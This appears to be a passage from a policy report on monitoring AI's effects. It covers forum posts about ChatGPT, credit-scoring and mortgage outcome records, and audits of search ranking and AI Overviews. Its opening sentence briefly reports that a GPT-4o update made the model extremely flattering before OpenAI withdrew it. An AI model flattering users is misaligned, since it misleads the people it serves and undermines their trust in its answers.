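Wide public attention came in late April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o extremely flattering. The October alert would have come six months earlier, but that lead is somewhat generous because Dai and colleagues chose the topic by hand in a retrospective study, already knowing that emotional use had become important. The December alert would still have come four months early, and it is a fairer test because a monitor who tracked all 64 topics would not have needed to guess which one mattered.

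The result depends more on the quality of the topic list than on the number of topics. With the first list, built from posts up to March 2023, the therapy topic never produced an alert, even when it was the only one tracked. The second list had a broader topic, medical and psychological advice. With all 64 topics tracked, that topic would have raised an alert only in May 2025, after the public knew. The dates in the table come from the third list, which happened to be ready about a month before GPT-4o appeared.

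OpenAI may also have learned little from an early alert, because its safety assessment of GPT-4o, published in August 2024, already discussed the possibility that users would become emotionally reliant on the model. Some newspapers covered chatbot therapy that autumn, mostly through personal stories. The alert would have been more useful to outsiders, who could have learned that such use was growing and started to measure its effects.

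The rule limits false alarms about growth but doesn't show whether the growth matters. Posts thanking ChatGPT would also have produced an alert in late October 2024, though few people would have investigated a rise in gratitude. Growth also doesn't imply harm. About 20% of the posts about therapy but not companionship were also personal stories about a positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Someone still has to read the posts behind each alert and decide what to do about them.

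### A small share of messages, a large share of complaints

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Over the following week, 1,332 posts on one forum expressed frustration with the new version, objected to losing GPT-4o or complained about missing conversations. Dai and colleagues found emotional engagement in at least 406 (30.5%) of these posts. Some users described grief, and others criticised new limits on how the model expressed emotion. Yet OpenAI's usage study had classified under 2% of messages as emotional or about companionship.

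A use's share of messages is a poor measure of how much it matters to people. A user might send fifty messages about spreadsheets and one about a bereavement, and care far more about the answer to that one. Anyone who ranked ChatGPT's uses by volume would have put emotional support near the bottom, and would not have expected so many people to be upset when the model changed.

One figure is a share of messages and the other a share of complaints, and people complain when they have lost something, so the contrast doesn't show that 30% of users were emotionally attached to ChatGPT. If, for illustration, 2% of users were emotionally engaged, they could account for 30.5% of the complaints by being about 21 times as likely to complain as everyone else. That would be evidence of strong feeling in a small group. The contrast also can't show whether these users were better or worse off for their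 attachment, because people may grieve for a companion whether it helped them or kept them from their friends.

Dai and colleagues warn that the forum is a highly imperfect sample of ChatGPT's users. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and well educated, and most people who use ChatGPT never post there. If lonely older people had begun to rely on chatbots in 2024, there might have been no sign of it on the forum. Like chatbot records, the forum has almost no information about embedded AI.

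### When AI stops being worth posting about

People are more likely to post about something that seems new or has upset them than about something routine, such as sending an email. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret a topic's frequency as a sign of what users consider worth posting about. By that measure, ChatGPT has become ordinary. They call this *domestication*, sociologists' term for the way people absorb an unfamiliar technology into everyday life.

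| Topic | Share of posts, January 2023 | Share of posts, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about future AI | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| How language models represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Google search | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Error messages and technical problems | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Memory features and saved data | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Users became less curious about what ChatGPT was and where it was heading, and more concerned with whether it worked. Requests for help changed in the same way. In January 2023, 61% of them were questions about how to use ChatGPT or requests for guidance, and 17% were about it not working as expected. By November 2025, these shares were 26% and 32%. People had developed firm expectations, and they posted when ChatGPT failed to meet them. This resembles the old observation that infrastructure becomes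 visible when it breaks down.

The word "chatbot" also became less common, presumably because people no longer needed a general term for something they used every day. Among posts that used it, the share about chatbots' psychological effects rose from 1% to 24%. Some users seem to have kept the more distant word for discussing AI as a problem.

A monitor could easily misread these trends. Posts about studying fell by three-quarters as a share of the forum while the total number of ChatGPT users was still growing, so the fall does not show that students had given it up. As an invented example, if the number of students using ChatGPT doubles while each becomes a quarter as likely to post about it, the number of posts halves even though exposure has doubled. Some of the discussion also probably moved to specialised forums, which would be another sign that such use had become routine.

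The alert rule is especially weak here because Dai and colleagues used it to detect topics that were becoming more common. A topic that becomes less common won't produce an alert, whatever is happening to the people who no longer mention it. If students gradually lost the ability to plan an essay because they always asked ChatGPT for an outline, the forum would probably have been most informative in early 2023, when machine-written outlines were new and the effect had hardly begun. By the time the loss was serious, asking for an outline might seem too normal to mention.

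Emotional use was easier to detect because it was still new in 2024 and people had strong feelings about it. If talking to a chatbot about a bad day becomes as common as looking up the weather, people could post about it less even as their reliance on it keeps growing. Monitors should therefore use public posts to discover new effects early, but not rely on them to track those effects for decades, even if platforms continue to give researchers access.

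Dai and colleagues suggest building platforms to collect people's experiences with AI. These could reach people who never use Reddit, but they would still miss experiences that people don't find remarkable enough to report. Surveys can cover things people would never bring up themselves. After an alert like the one in October 2024, a monitor could ask a random sample of adults how often they had turned to a chatbot for emotional support in the past week, and whom else they had talked to. If the monitor repeated the questions every year, the data would still include people who had stopped thinking of the habit as unusual.

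## Requiring records of outcomes: the example of credit scoring

Surveys miss some effects because people can only report what they know about. In the earlier example of faulty screening software, none of the applicants could have reported in a survey what had happened to them. Someone with the full list of decisions would see that hires had fallen from 500 to 400, a drop more than three times its standard error. If the list also gave each applicant's sex and race, they could check whether the fault had hurt some groups more than others.

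An *outcome record* is a standard record that an organisation keeps of each decision and whom it affected, so that others can compare groups. American mortgage lenders have supplied a public version since 1990. People have argued ever since about what it proves, and their arguments are useful for deciding what a record of AI decisions should contain.

### How a number for lenders reached landlords

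A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. In the United States, three large credit bureaus use reports from lenders to keep files on what people owe and whether they pay on time. The files don't include race or income. To build a score, a company such as Fair Isaac (FICO) takes a large sample of old files and finds out which of the people in them later fell behind. It then fits a statistical model that gives points for features of the file, such as late payments, the share of a credit limit in use and the age of the oldest account. The same model is used to score new applicants' files.

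FICO launched its general-purpose score in 1989, and lenders adopted it widely in the 1990s. Other businesses then began using it too. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) lists rental housing, insurance and hiring alongside lending, although employers usually see a version of the credit file instead of a score. Insurers could fit their own models to claims records, but a landlord who rejects applicants below a certain score is using a forecast of loan repayment to predict whether they will pay rent.

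### What the people being scored could find out

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people see their credit files and dispute mistakes. A lender or landlord who turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them which bureau supplied it, so they know which bureau's file to check.

This right helped individuals for decades before anyone had a good estimate of how common mistakes were. The FTC called its 2012 study of credit files the first national one to involve all the main groups in credit reporting. According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, 1,001 volunteers checked their files from the three bureaus with the help of a study associate. They disputed significant mistakes in the usual way, and FTC researchers had FICO recalculate the scores. Twenty-six percent of the volunteers found at least one error that might affect their score,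 and 5% had errors that could have meant worse terms for loans or insurance. At that rate, about ten million of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files would have errors that serious.

The bureaus corrected an error for about one volunteer in five. insideARM reported that most volunteers with unresolved disputes still thought their file was wrong when the FTC followed up. The study had no independent way to decide who was right in these cases. It also couldn't count mistakes that volunteers didn't recognise.

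The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gives applicants a right to the specific reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to name the main reasons, such as recent late payments, and not just say that the applicant's score was too low. An applicant can act on those reasons, but has no way of knowing whether the lender overlooked similar late payments by another applicant.

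Comparing applicants requires records of many decisions. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 arose from complaints that banks had marked out parts of cities where they would not lend. It required banks to report how many mortgages they granted in each area, but not who had applied. In 1989, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, a regional branch of the US central bank, used such data to compare the city's neighbourhoods. They found that Boston's Black neighbourhoods had 24% fewer new mortgages per owner-occupied home than its white ones, after allowing for income and other economic differences. They couldn't tell whether the cause was lenders, sellers, estate agents or a shortage of applications.

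Congress amended the Act that year to require lenders to report every application, including the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. The first results, for 1990, showed that lenders nationwide refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. In Boston, lenders refused high-income minority applicants at a higher rate than low-income white ones.

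### The Boston study

Lenders replied that the new data left out credit histories, existing debts and the size of the loan compared with the value of the home. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, set out to collect the missing information. They asked lenders and underwriters what mattered in a decision, then requested 38 more facts about each application from the 131 lenders in the area that had received at least 25 applications. The request covered all Black and Hispanic applicants in 1990 and a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. The final sample had 3,062 applications, 722 of them from Black or Hispanic applicants. Lenders had refused 28.1% of those 722, compared with 10.3% of the white applicants.

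The added facts made a large difference to how well the researchers could account for lenders' decisions:

| Monthly debt payments as a share of income | Actual refusal rate | Predicted from the public data | Predicted with the added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% or less | 9.9% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| 36–40% | 14.4% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 40% | 38.8% | 16.2% | 32.3% |

An analyst with only the public data could barely tell a safe applicant from a heavily indebted one, so any difference between racial groups in those data might have come from differences in their finances.

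To test for that, Munnell and colleagues used *logistic regression*, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. If *p* is the probability of refusal, their equation has the form

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + 0.68*r*

Each *x* is a fact such as the applicant's debt payments or credit history, and *r* is 1 for a Black or Hispanic applicant and 0 for a white one. Since *e* to the power 0.68 is about 2, being Black or Hispanic roughly doubled the odds of refusal for applicants with the same *x* values. Doubling the odds raises a very strong applicant's chance of refusal only from 1% to 2%, but raises a weak applicant's from 40% to 57%.

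That is largely why there are two published figures for the remaining gap. The 1992 paper started from white applicants and estimated that lenders would have refused 17% of minority applicants with the same characteristics, instead of 11%. The 1996 version started from minority applicants, who had weaker finances on average. Boston Fed (2020) reports that lenders refused 28% of them and would have refused 20% of white applicants like them. In both versions, the added facts explain more than half of the original 18-point gap but leave a substantial part unexplained.

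Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants who had no flaws in their credentials. But more than 80% of all applicants had some flaw, which lenders could choose to overlook, and they seem to have done so more readily for white applicants. An examiner who read the files one by one would have found a legitimate reason for almost every refusal, and the refusal letters could all have been accurate. Researchers could see the pattern only by pooling many lenders' decisions, because most lenders had too few minority applicants to analyse separately.

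### The objections

The study drew fierce criticism, which Browne and Tootell (1995), two of its researchers, answered at length. The most persistent objection was that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, those who got loans should default less often than white borrowers. Critics cited similar foreclosure rates in white and minority neighbourhoods as evidence that minority borrowers did not default less often.

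Browne and Tootell used an invented example to show what is wrong with this argument. Suppose lenders accept white applicants with a default risk of up to 5%, but minority applicants only up to 4%:

| Risk of default | White applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 20% | 5% |
| 1–2% | 25% | 15% |
| 2–3% | 15% | 30% |
| 3–4% | 15% | 20% |
| 4–5% | 15% | 15% (all refused) |
| Over 5% | 10% (all refused) | 15% (all refused) |
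| **Average default rate of those accepted** | **2.3%** | **2.4%** |

Although the lenders discriminate, the minority borrowers they accept default slightly more often, because a smaller share of them are in the safest groups. Applicants in Boston differed in much the same way. The foreclosure figures were also unsuitable because they didn't include the owners' race, and over half of the minority applicants in the study wanted to buy in mainly white areas.

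A better objection was that the researchers might still have missed something. Their survey had asked whether each applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines. Including the answer in the equation reduced the estimated effect of race, though the effect remained statistically significant. Browne and Tootell replied that lenders had answered this question when they already knew whom they had refused. Lenders had said that some of the applicants they refused failed the guidelines, even though those applicants had almost no recorded credit problems. The reply is plausible, but nobody could check it, because the lenders hadn't recorded their judgment of each credit history when they decided on the application.

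Other critics argued that applicants negotiate, for example by offering a larger deposit when they expect a refusal, which could distort the estimates. Browne and Tootell doubted that many could afford to, because recent buyers nationally had median liquid assets of only $1,036. The evidence is mixed on the complaint that the equation explained decisions poorly. It classified 89% of applications correctly, but predicting approval for everyone would have been correct for 85.5%. The table of refusal rates by debt is better evidence that the equation captured what lenders cared about. The original filings certainly contained some errors. One suburban bank had listed 51 white applicants as Hispanic, and discovered the mistake when the researchers asked it for more information.

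The study is good evidence that Boston's lenders treated similar applicants differently on average. It can't show that a particular lender or loan officer meant to discriminate, or that any one applicant would have got a loan if they had been white.

More recent data show a smaller gap. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential mortgage records that include credit scores and the recommendations of automated systems that don't use race. These factors explained most of the gap in refusals. The remaining 1 to 2 percentage points were at least partly due to risk factors that the researchers couldn't observe. Lenders may have become fairer since 1990, or the newer records may account for more of the differences in risk. The data also omit people whom lenders discouraged from applying. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the researchers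 warned that overt discrimination could return if the government relaxed fair-lending enforcement.

### Are the scores themselves fair?

An analyst who compares only people with the same credit score assumes that the score is equally fair to every group. If it is less fair to one group, the comparison will not show this.

Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study the effects of credit scoring. Comparing racial groups was difficult because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, except for mortgages and a few other purposes. For its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), the Federal Reserve Board matched about 300,000 anonymous credit files with demographic data from Social Security records. Its staff also built their own scoring model to see how each factor worked. On a scale where 50 is the middle of the population, the average score was about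 54 for white people, 55 for Asian people, 38 for Hispanic people and 26 for Black people. The staff found little sign that the factors were acting as substitutes for race. Black borrowers fell behind on payments somewhat more often than their scores predicted, and recent immigrants less often.

PropertyCasualty360's *Fed Finds No Race Bias in Credit Scoring* (2007) quotes the Federal Reserve Board's conclusion that it had no evidence of any group experiencing "markedly greater changes in credit availability or affordability" because of scoring. The headline went further than the evidence, because most kinds of loan had no records by race from before lenders used scores, and the Board would have needed those records to show how scoring had changed each group's access to credit.

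Blattner and Nelson instead measured how precisely a score separates good risks from bad ones within each group. They combined credit files for about 50 million people with data on income, race and mortgages. Scores were about 5% less accurate at predicting default for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for people in the lowest fifth of incomes. This was mainly because these groups' files contained less information, so a more sophisticated model would not have helped much.

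A score can be right on average for a group and still harm many people in it. In an invented example, two equally creditworthy groups of 100 applicants each include 15 people who would default, and a lender accepts anyone with a predicted risk below 10%. In the first group, detailed files let the lender pick out 60 people of whom only 3 would default, a risk of 5%, so it accepts all 60. In the second, the files contain so little that the best 60 it can pick include 7 who would default, a risk of almost 12%, so it refuses everybody. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups.

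An outcome record with race, scores and decisions would reveal the gap in this example. To find its cause, an analyst would also need to know how loans turned out, but lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

### The law in late 2026

For decades, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law, even unintentionally, through a practice that hurt a protected group more than others if it couldn't justify the practice. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. It interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering only intentional discrimination. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact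 in its supervision and enforcement.

Four organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, are suing to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The change matters most for car loans, credit cards and other borrowing unrelated to housing. As of April, disparate-impact claims were still possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).

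Lenders still have to report mortgage records, but the requirements may change. In 2026, lenders with assets of $59 million or less are exempt, a threshold the CFPB adjusts for inflation. *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), a presidential order of 13 March, directed the CFPB to consider raising the threshold for smaller banks, excluding inquiries from the records, and strengthening privacy protections. The order did not itself change what lenders report.

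A newer set of records, on loans to small businesses, will start with less detail than the CFPB planned in 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* lists five items the agency dropped in May, including prices and reasons for refusal. Lenders must comply from January 2028. The CFPB says it intends to add to the records over time, as happened with mortgage records. But without prices or reasons for refusal, analysts will face much the same problem as the Boston researchers in 1991.

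### An outcome record for an AI system

A public register can show that an agency or employer uses an AI system, and an outside audit can test the system with invented applicants. Neither shows what happened to the real ones. For software that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims, the operator could record the following for each case:

| Field | What the operator records | Why an analyst needs it |
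|---|---|---|
| Case | A random number in place of a name; dates of application and decision | To link later entries and measure delays |
| Entry | Full application, abandoned form, or inquiry that went no further | To find people who gave up or whom staff discouraged |
| System | Supplier, model version and any cut-off score | To notice when the software changed |
| Facts used | The information that the software processed, such as qualifications or declared income | To compare similar people and find mistakes |
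| Output | The score, rank or recommendation | To separate the software's effect from that of staff |
| Human role | Whether a person reviewed the case and followed the recommendation | To find bias in how staff use the output |
| Decision | Interview, job offer or rejection; benefit paid, reduced, refused or under investigation | To calculate rates for each group |
| Reasons | Specific reasons, entered at the time | To prevent explanations written afterwards |
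| Group | Sex, race, age band and disability, as the person describes them | To compare groups |
| Challenge | Any correction or appeal, and its result | To see who gets mistakes put right |
| Later result | Whether the person was still in the job a year later, or the benefit decision proved wrong | To check the software's predictions |

Recording the software's output separately from the recruiter's decision helps to locate a problem. If the software ranks women as highly as men but recruiters interview fewer of them, a new model won't help. If the ranks already differ, the operator should examine the facts that the software uses. This is harder with language models, because their input may be a whole CV or letter instead of a fixed list of facts. The operator would then need to keep the document and the instructions given to the model, and an analyst would have to decide which parts of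 the document were relevant.

Just as a lender can't see whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, an employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done. It could interview a small random share of those just below the cut-off and record how they did. A benefits agency could have experienced staff reassess a random sample of refused claims without seeing the software's recommendation. Both checks cost money, but without them the operator will learn only about its mistaken approvals.

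Most employers will have too few applicants to detect a difference in hiring rates between groups on their own. Detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 4% at two standard errors requires about 3,400 applicants from each group. A firm with 300 applicants of each sex a year would need more than 11 years to collect that many. Every operator should therefore use the same fields and definitions, so that a regulator can pool their records, as the Boston researchers did with 131 lenders.

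Cost need not be a serious obstacle. At the few Boston lenders that tracked it, staff had to search through loan files, which took about an hour and $30 per loan. Screening software already holds most of these facts, but adding the reasons, group data and later results would take extra work.

### Privacy and the case against group data

The fields that make a record useful can also be used to identify people. Before releasing their data, the Boston researchers removed the lender's name, the neighbourhood and the applicant's occupation. Other economists could still check the main result, but they couldn't compare named lenders or neighbourhoods. A record of AI decisions would need at least two versions. The public could see counts for groups above a minimum size, and regulators and approved researchers could work with individual cases on secure computers. Benefit records need particular care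 because they may contain a diagnosis or a history of domestic violence, and a leak could put someone in danger.

Recording race or disability at all raises stronger objections. An organisation that holds the information can use it to discriminate, which is one reason Regulation B restricts lenders from asking. Applicants who suspect this may refuse to answer, but a claimant who depends on a benefit may not feel free to refuse. A future government could use a list of people by ethnicity for purposes that nobody agreed to. Opponents of disparate-impact rules add that employers who fear a lawsuit over their figures may hire by quota. Racial categories are also crude, and a gap between two broad groups can conceal larger gaps within them.

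Analysts still need group data when records leave them out, so they tend to guess people's race from surnames and addresses, which creates a new privacy problem. Wrong guesses also shrink the measured gap between groups, just as mistakes about who uses AI do.

The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep group data away from those who make the decisions. A separate body could collect the data under the random case number and never share them with the operator's staff or software. It could ask small employers for the data only every few years, with enough firms taking part each time to allow a comparison. These safeguards wouldn't protect anyone from a government determined to seize the list, so the body should delete individual entries once it has finished its analysis, even though later researchers couldn't then use them to study new questions. In a country where people have good reason to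 fear such a list, a voluntary survey of applicants would be safer, though it wouldn't show what happened to those who declined to answer.

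## Testing systems from outside: the example of search ranking

Lenders and employers can keep outcome records because they make decisions about named people. A search engine makes no such decision when it lists a web page thirtieth. The page's owner gets no refusal letter, and the person searching sees only one list, not the lists other people got or the ones another ranking method would have produced. If a ranking led a million people to slightly worse advice about back pain, none of them would have another ranking to compare it with.

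An *outside audit* is a test of a system by people who do not run it. Researchers have audited search engines for well over a decade, longer than they have audited almost any other widely used algorithm.

### Why ranking is a political matter

Introna and Nissenbaum (2000) argued in *The internet as a democratic medium* that search engines raise political issues as well as technical ones. *The Politics of Search* (2010) credits them with introducing scholars to the subject. The pair thought that search engines systematically favoured some sites over others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. A 1999 study, cited in The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, found that the web had some 800 million pages and that no leading search engine indexed more than about 16% of them.

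They also argued that competition between search engines would not solve the problem, because the web is a public good and less visible sites need access to it too. UCL Digital Press' *Does Google shape what we know?* objects that it is hard to see what search engines bias people towards, other than the preferences people already have. But a search engine must infer those preferences, partly from clicks, and people click more on whatever comes first, so a page can seem popular because of its position.

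### Accounts that differ in one respect

Automated accounts can reveal what makes a search engine treat people differently. Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, tested Google in this way in autumn 2012:

1. They created accounts that differed in a single feature, such as the owner's age.
2. They added an exact duplicate of one account.
3. Software entered the same 120 searches from every account at the same moment, each day for a week.
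4. They compared the accounts' results, using the difference between the two identical accounts as a measure of noise.

The duplicate account is essential because identical accounts don't always get identical results. Google updates its index, its data centres can return different results, and it runs experiments on its users. One search can also affect the next. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the shop "urban outfitters" got results about Hawaii as well as Boston. This effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the software waited eleven minutes between searches.

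Only location and whether the user was logged in made a measurable difference. Logging in mainly changed the order of the results. Gender, age, browser, past searches, past clicks and browsing history had no effect above the noise.

The researchers also paid 200 people to run 80 searches each, while two fresh accounts repeated every search at the same time. On average, 11.7% of the real users' results differed because of personalisation, and many of these differences were related to location. This is a minimum, because Google turned off some personalisation for the type of connection the study used.

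The method is good at finding causes, but fake accounts have short and artificial histories. The method also can't detect a bias that affects everyone. If Google ranked its own services above better ones for all users, the test account and its duplicate would get the same distorted list. Hannak and colleagues also warn that the results become outdated quickly because Google keeps changing its software. The same problem affected Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches.

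### What volunteers see and what they choose

In 2023, Ronald Robertson and colleagues instead used records from real people. Volunteers installed a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. It recorded the links Google showed them, the ones they followed, and the other pages they visited, according to Scimex's *Are Google Search algorithms creating an online 'echo chamber'*. Northeastern University reports that the data covered 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 people in 2020.

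The volunteers' politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan or unreliable news Google showed them. Their politics was more consistently related to which results they followed, and they engaged with more partisan news overall than they saw in their search results. Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google* quotes the researchers as concluding that Google Search contributed little to engagement with unreliable news compared with other factors, such as people going straight to their preferred news sites.

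This is fairly strong evidence against the *filter bubble*, the idea that search engines show people mostly what they already agree with. It is weaker evidence that ranking has no effect on what people read. The volunteers chose their own search terms, and they could click only on links Google offered. If Google had hidden a useful source from everyone, left-wing and right-wing volunteers would have missed it equally, and comparing the two groups would not have revealed this.

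### Experiments that change the order

Neither method shows whether the order of results changes anyone's mind. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) included in testimony to a US Senate committee. Their American participants read short biographies of two candidates in Australia's 2010 election, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and chose one. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine and chose again. Everyone could view the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed.

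After three small experiments in San Diego, with 102 people each, the researchers ran a larger one online with 2,100 people from all 50 states. They disguised the bias by putting a page that favoured the other candidate third in the list. Each group had 700 people:

| Order of results | Chose Gillard before searching | Chose Gillard after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring Gillard | 317 (45%) | 489 (70%) |
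| Favouring neither | 333 (48%) | 377 (54%) |
| Favouring Abbott | 316 (45%) | 228 (33%) |

Compared with the neutral order, one biased order raised Gillard's share by 16 percentage points and the other lowered it by 21. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the order almost certainly caused these differences. More than 91% of participants showed no sign of noticing the bias.

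Epstein and Robertson reported a larger number, a "vote manipulation power" of 37.1%. This is the percentage increase in people choosing the favoured candidate in the two biased groups combined, from 701 to 961. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that it adds together shifts towards both candidates, when a real manipulator would favour only one. Many readers took 37.1% to be the share of voters who changed their minds, and she is right that it was not. The extra 260 people made up 19% of the 1,400 in those groups. However, each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a 19% switch in an evenly split race between two candidates changes the margin by about 37 points. The 37.1% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect on the margin among undecided voters.

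The effect was much smaller in a real election. During India's 2014 campaign, the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,150 undecided voters and three well-known candidates. Votes for the favoured candidates rose from 728 to 805, an increase of 10.6%. Zweig calculates that the ranking shifted the votes of 2% to 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate. No group saw a neutral order, so some of that shift may have come simply from reading about the candidates.

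Two larger figures from the paper often appear in the press. The "20% or more" in its summary comes from the Indian data after the researchers removed 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They reasoned that a search engine could avoid showing biased results to such people, but it would need to identify them beforehand. The 80% figure is for one subgroup in the American experiment, moderate Republicans. Zweig points out that anyone who examines enough subgroups will find an extreme one by chance.

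There are other reasons not to apply these results directly to elections. The participants voted immediately after searching, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that shifts of opinion in a laboratory usually don't last. Real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. But a real search engine could influence voters every day for months, which experiments this short can't test. Above all, the experiments show what a biased ranking could do but provide no evidence that Google's ranking was biased.

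Later experiments suggest that the effect is real when people know little about a subject. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found a 39.0% shift on the same measure among 3,600 people from 39 countries. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested people without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. On AI, the number who chose the view the search results favoured rose from 124 to 155 out of 246.

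Elections may therefore be poorly suited to studying the effects of ranking, because voters often know the candidates well. Most people have much weaker opinions about boilers, pension funds or a new medicine, and no campaign is trying to correct what they read. An auditor who suspects a past bias can't check for it, because search results disappear once people have seen them. Epstein and Li propose permanent systems for saving the results, which would also give auditors a baseline for comparison.

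### When an answer replaces the list

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, short summaries that often appear above the search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced a summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source within the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

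*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same figures and warns that such data cannot establish cause. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may have no reason to click on anything, even without a summary. Pew Research Center also had to repeat the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so it will have misclassified some pages.

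A field experiment in early 2026 avoided these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 got Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or found ways around it that the researchers treated their results as exploratory. The first two groups made 70,132 searches:

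| | Google as usual | Summaries removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered a summary** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that triggered no summary** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without such a click | 50% | 47% |

The summaries reduced clicks by 38% when they appeared, a figure that Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. As a check on the method, the lower half of the table covers pages that the extension did not change. The two groups should have behaved alike on those pages, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant.

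The left-hand column shows that, among people who saw Google as usual, searches with a summary had 40% fewer clicks than searches without one. This simple comparison comes close to the true effect of 38%. The warning about cause was sensible, but in this sample the type of search made little difference to the number of clicks.

Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches, so they reduced clicks to outside websites by roughly 16% overall. Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search page or were unsure, and those without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. A survey of users would therefore have missed the drop in visits to outside websites.

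Two weeks is too short to find out whether websites that lose visitors publish less, or whether the summaries get worse as a result. The early signs are also hard to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. But AI Overviews didn't exist for the first two of those years, so they can't have caused the whole decline.

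Fewer clicks can also be good for users. *Good abandonment* is the term for a search that ends without a click because the person already has what they wanted. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes one ranking change that increased clicks but reduced predicted good abandonment. Another did the reverse, so an auditor who counted only clicks would have misjudged both changes.

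The answers may even broaden what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment in which The Washington Post showed some of 37,561 readers an AI answer above the search results on its site. The researchers concluded that the answers spread readers' attention more widely and increased the information they had in common. The answers drew only on the Post's articles, so the result may not apply to the open web.

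An AI-written answer is harder to audit than a list of search results. With a list, a researcher can count how many links two pages share. Two AI answers may have no sentence in common and still give the same advice, or be nearly identical except that one omits a side effect. Auditors therefore have to compare what the answers claim, which takes human judges or another AI model. The wording can also vary between identical requests, so auditors have to repeat each request more times to distinguish a real difference from random variation.

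A list of search results at least shows people that other sources exist, and their clicks record which ones they preferred. People who accept a single answer leave no such record and may never learn that the sources disagreed. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) describes experiments on whether one biased answer, shown above search results or spoken by a simulated Alexa, changes voting preferences. The same objections apply to using those results to predict elections, but the worry about unfamiliar subjects is greater because someone who hears one spoken answer has no other results to read.

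### What the Digital Services Act adds

Outside tests can show what appears on the screen, but usually not why. For example, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google doesn't publish its criteria for showing or withholding a summary. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives regulators and some researchers a way to ask for such information. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search and Bing.

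Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks of their services every year, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. They must also do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the Act.

Article 40 lets researchers ask a company for publicly accessible data or apply to a national regulator for internal data. The detailed rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern risks to society in the EU or measures to reduce those risks. A company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade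 secrets, but it must then suggest an alternative.

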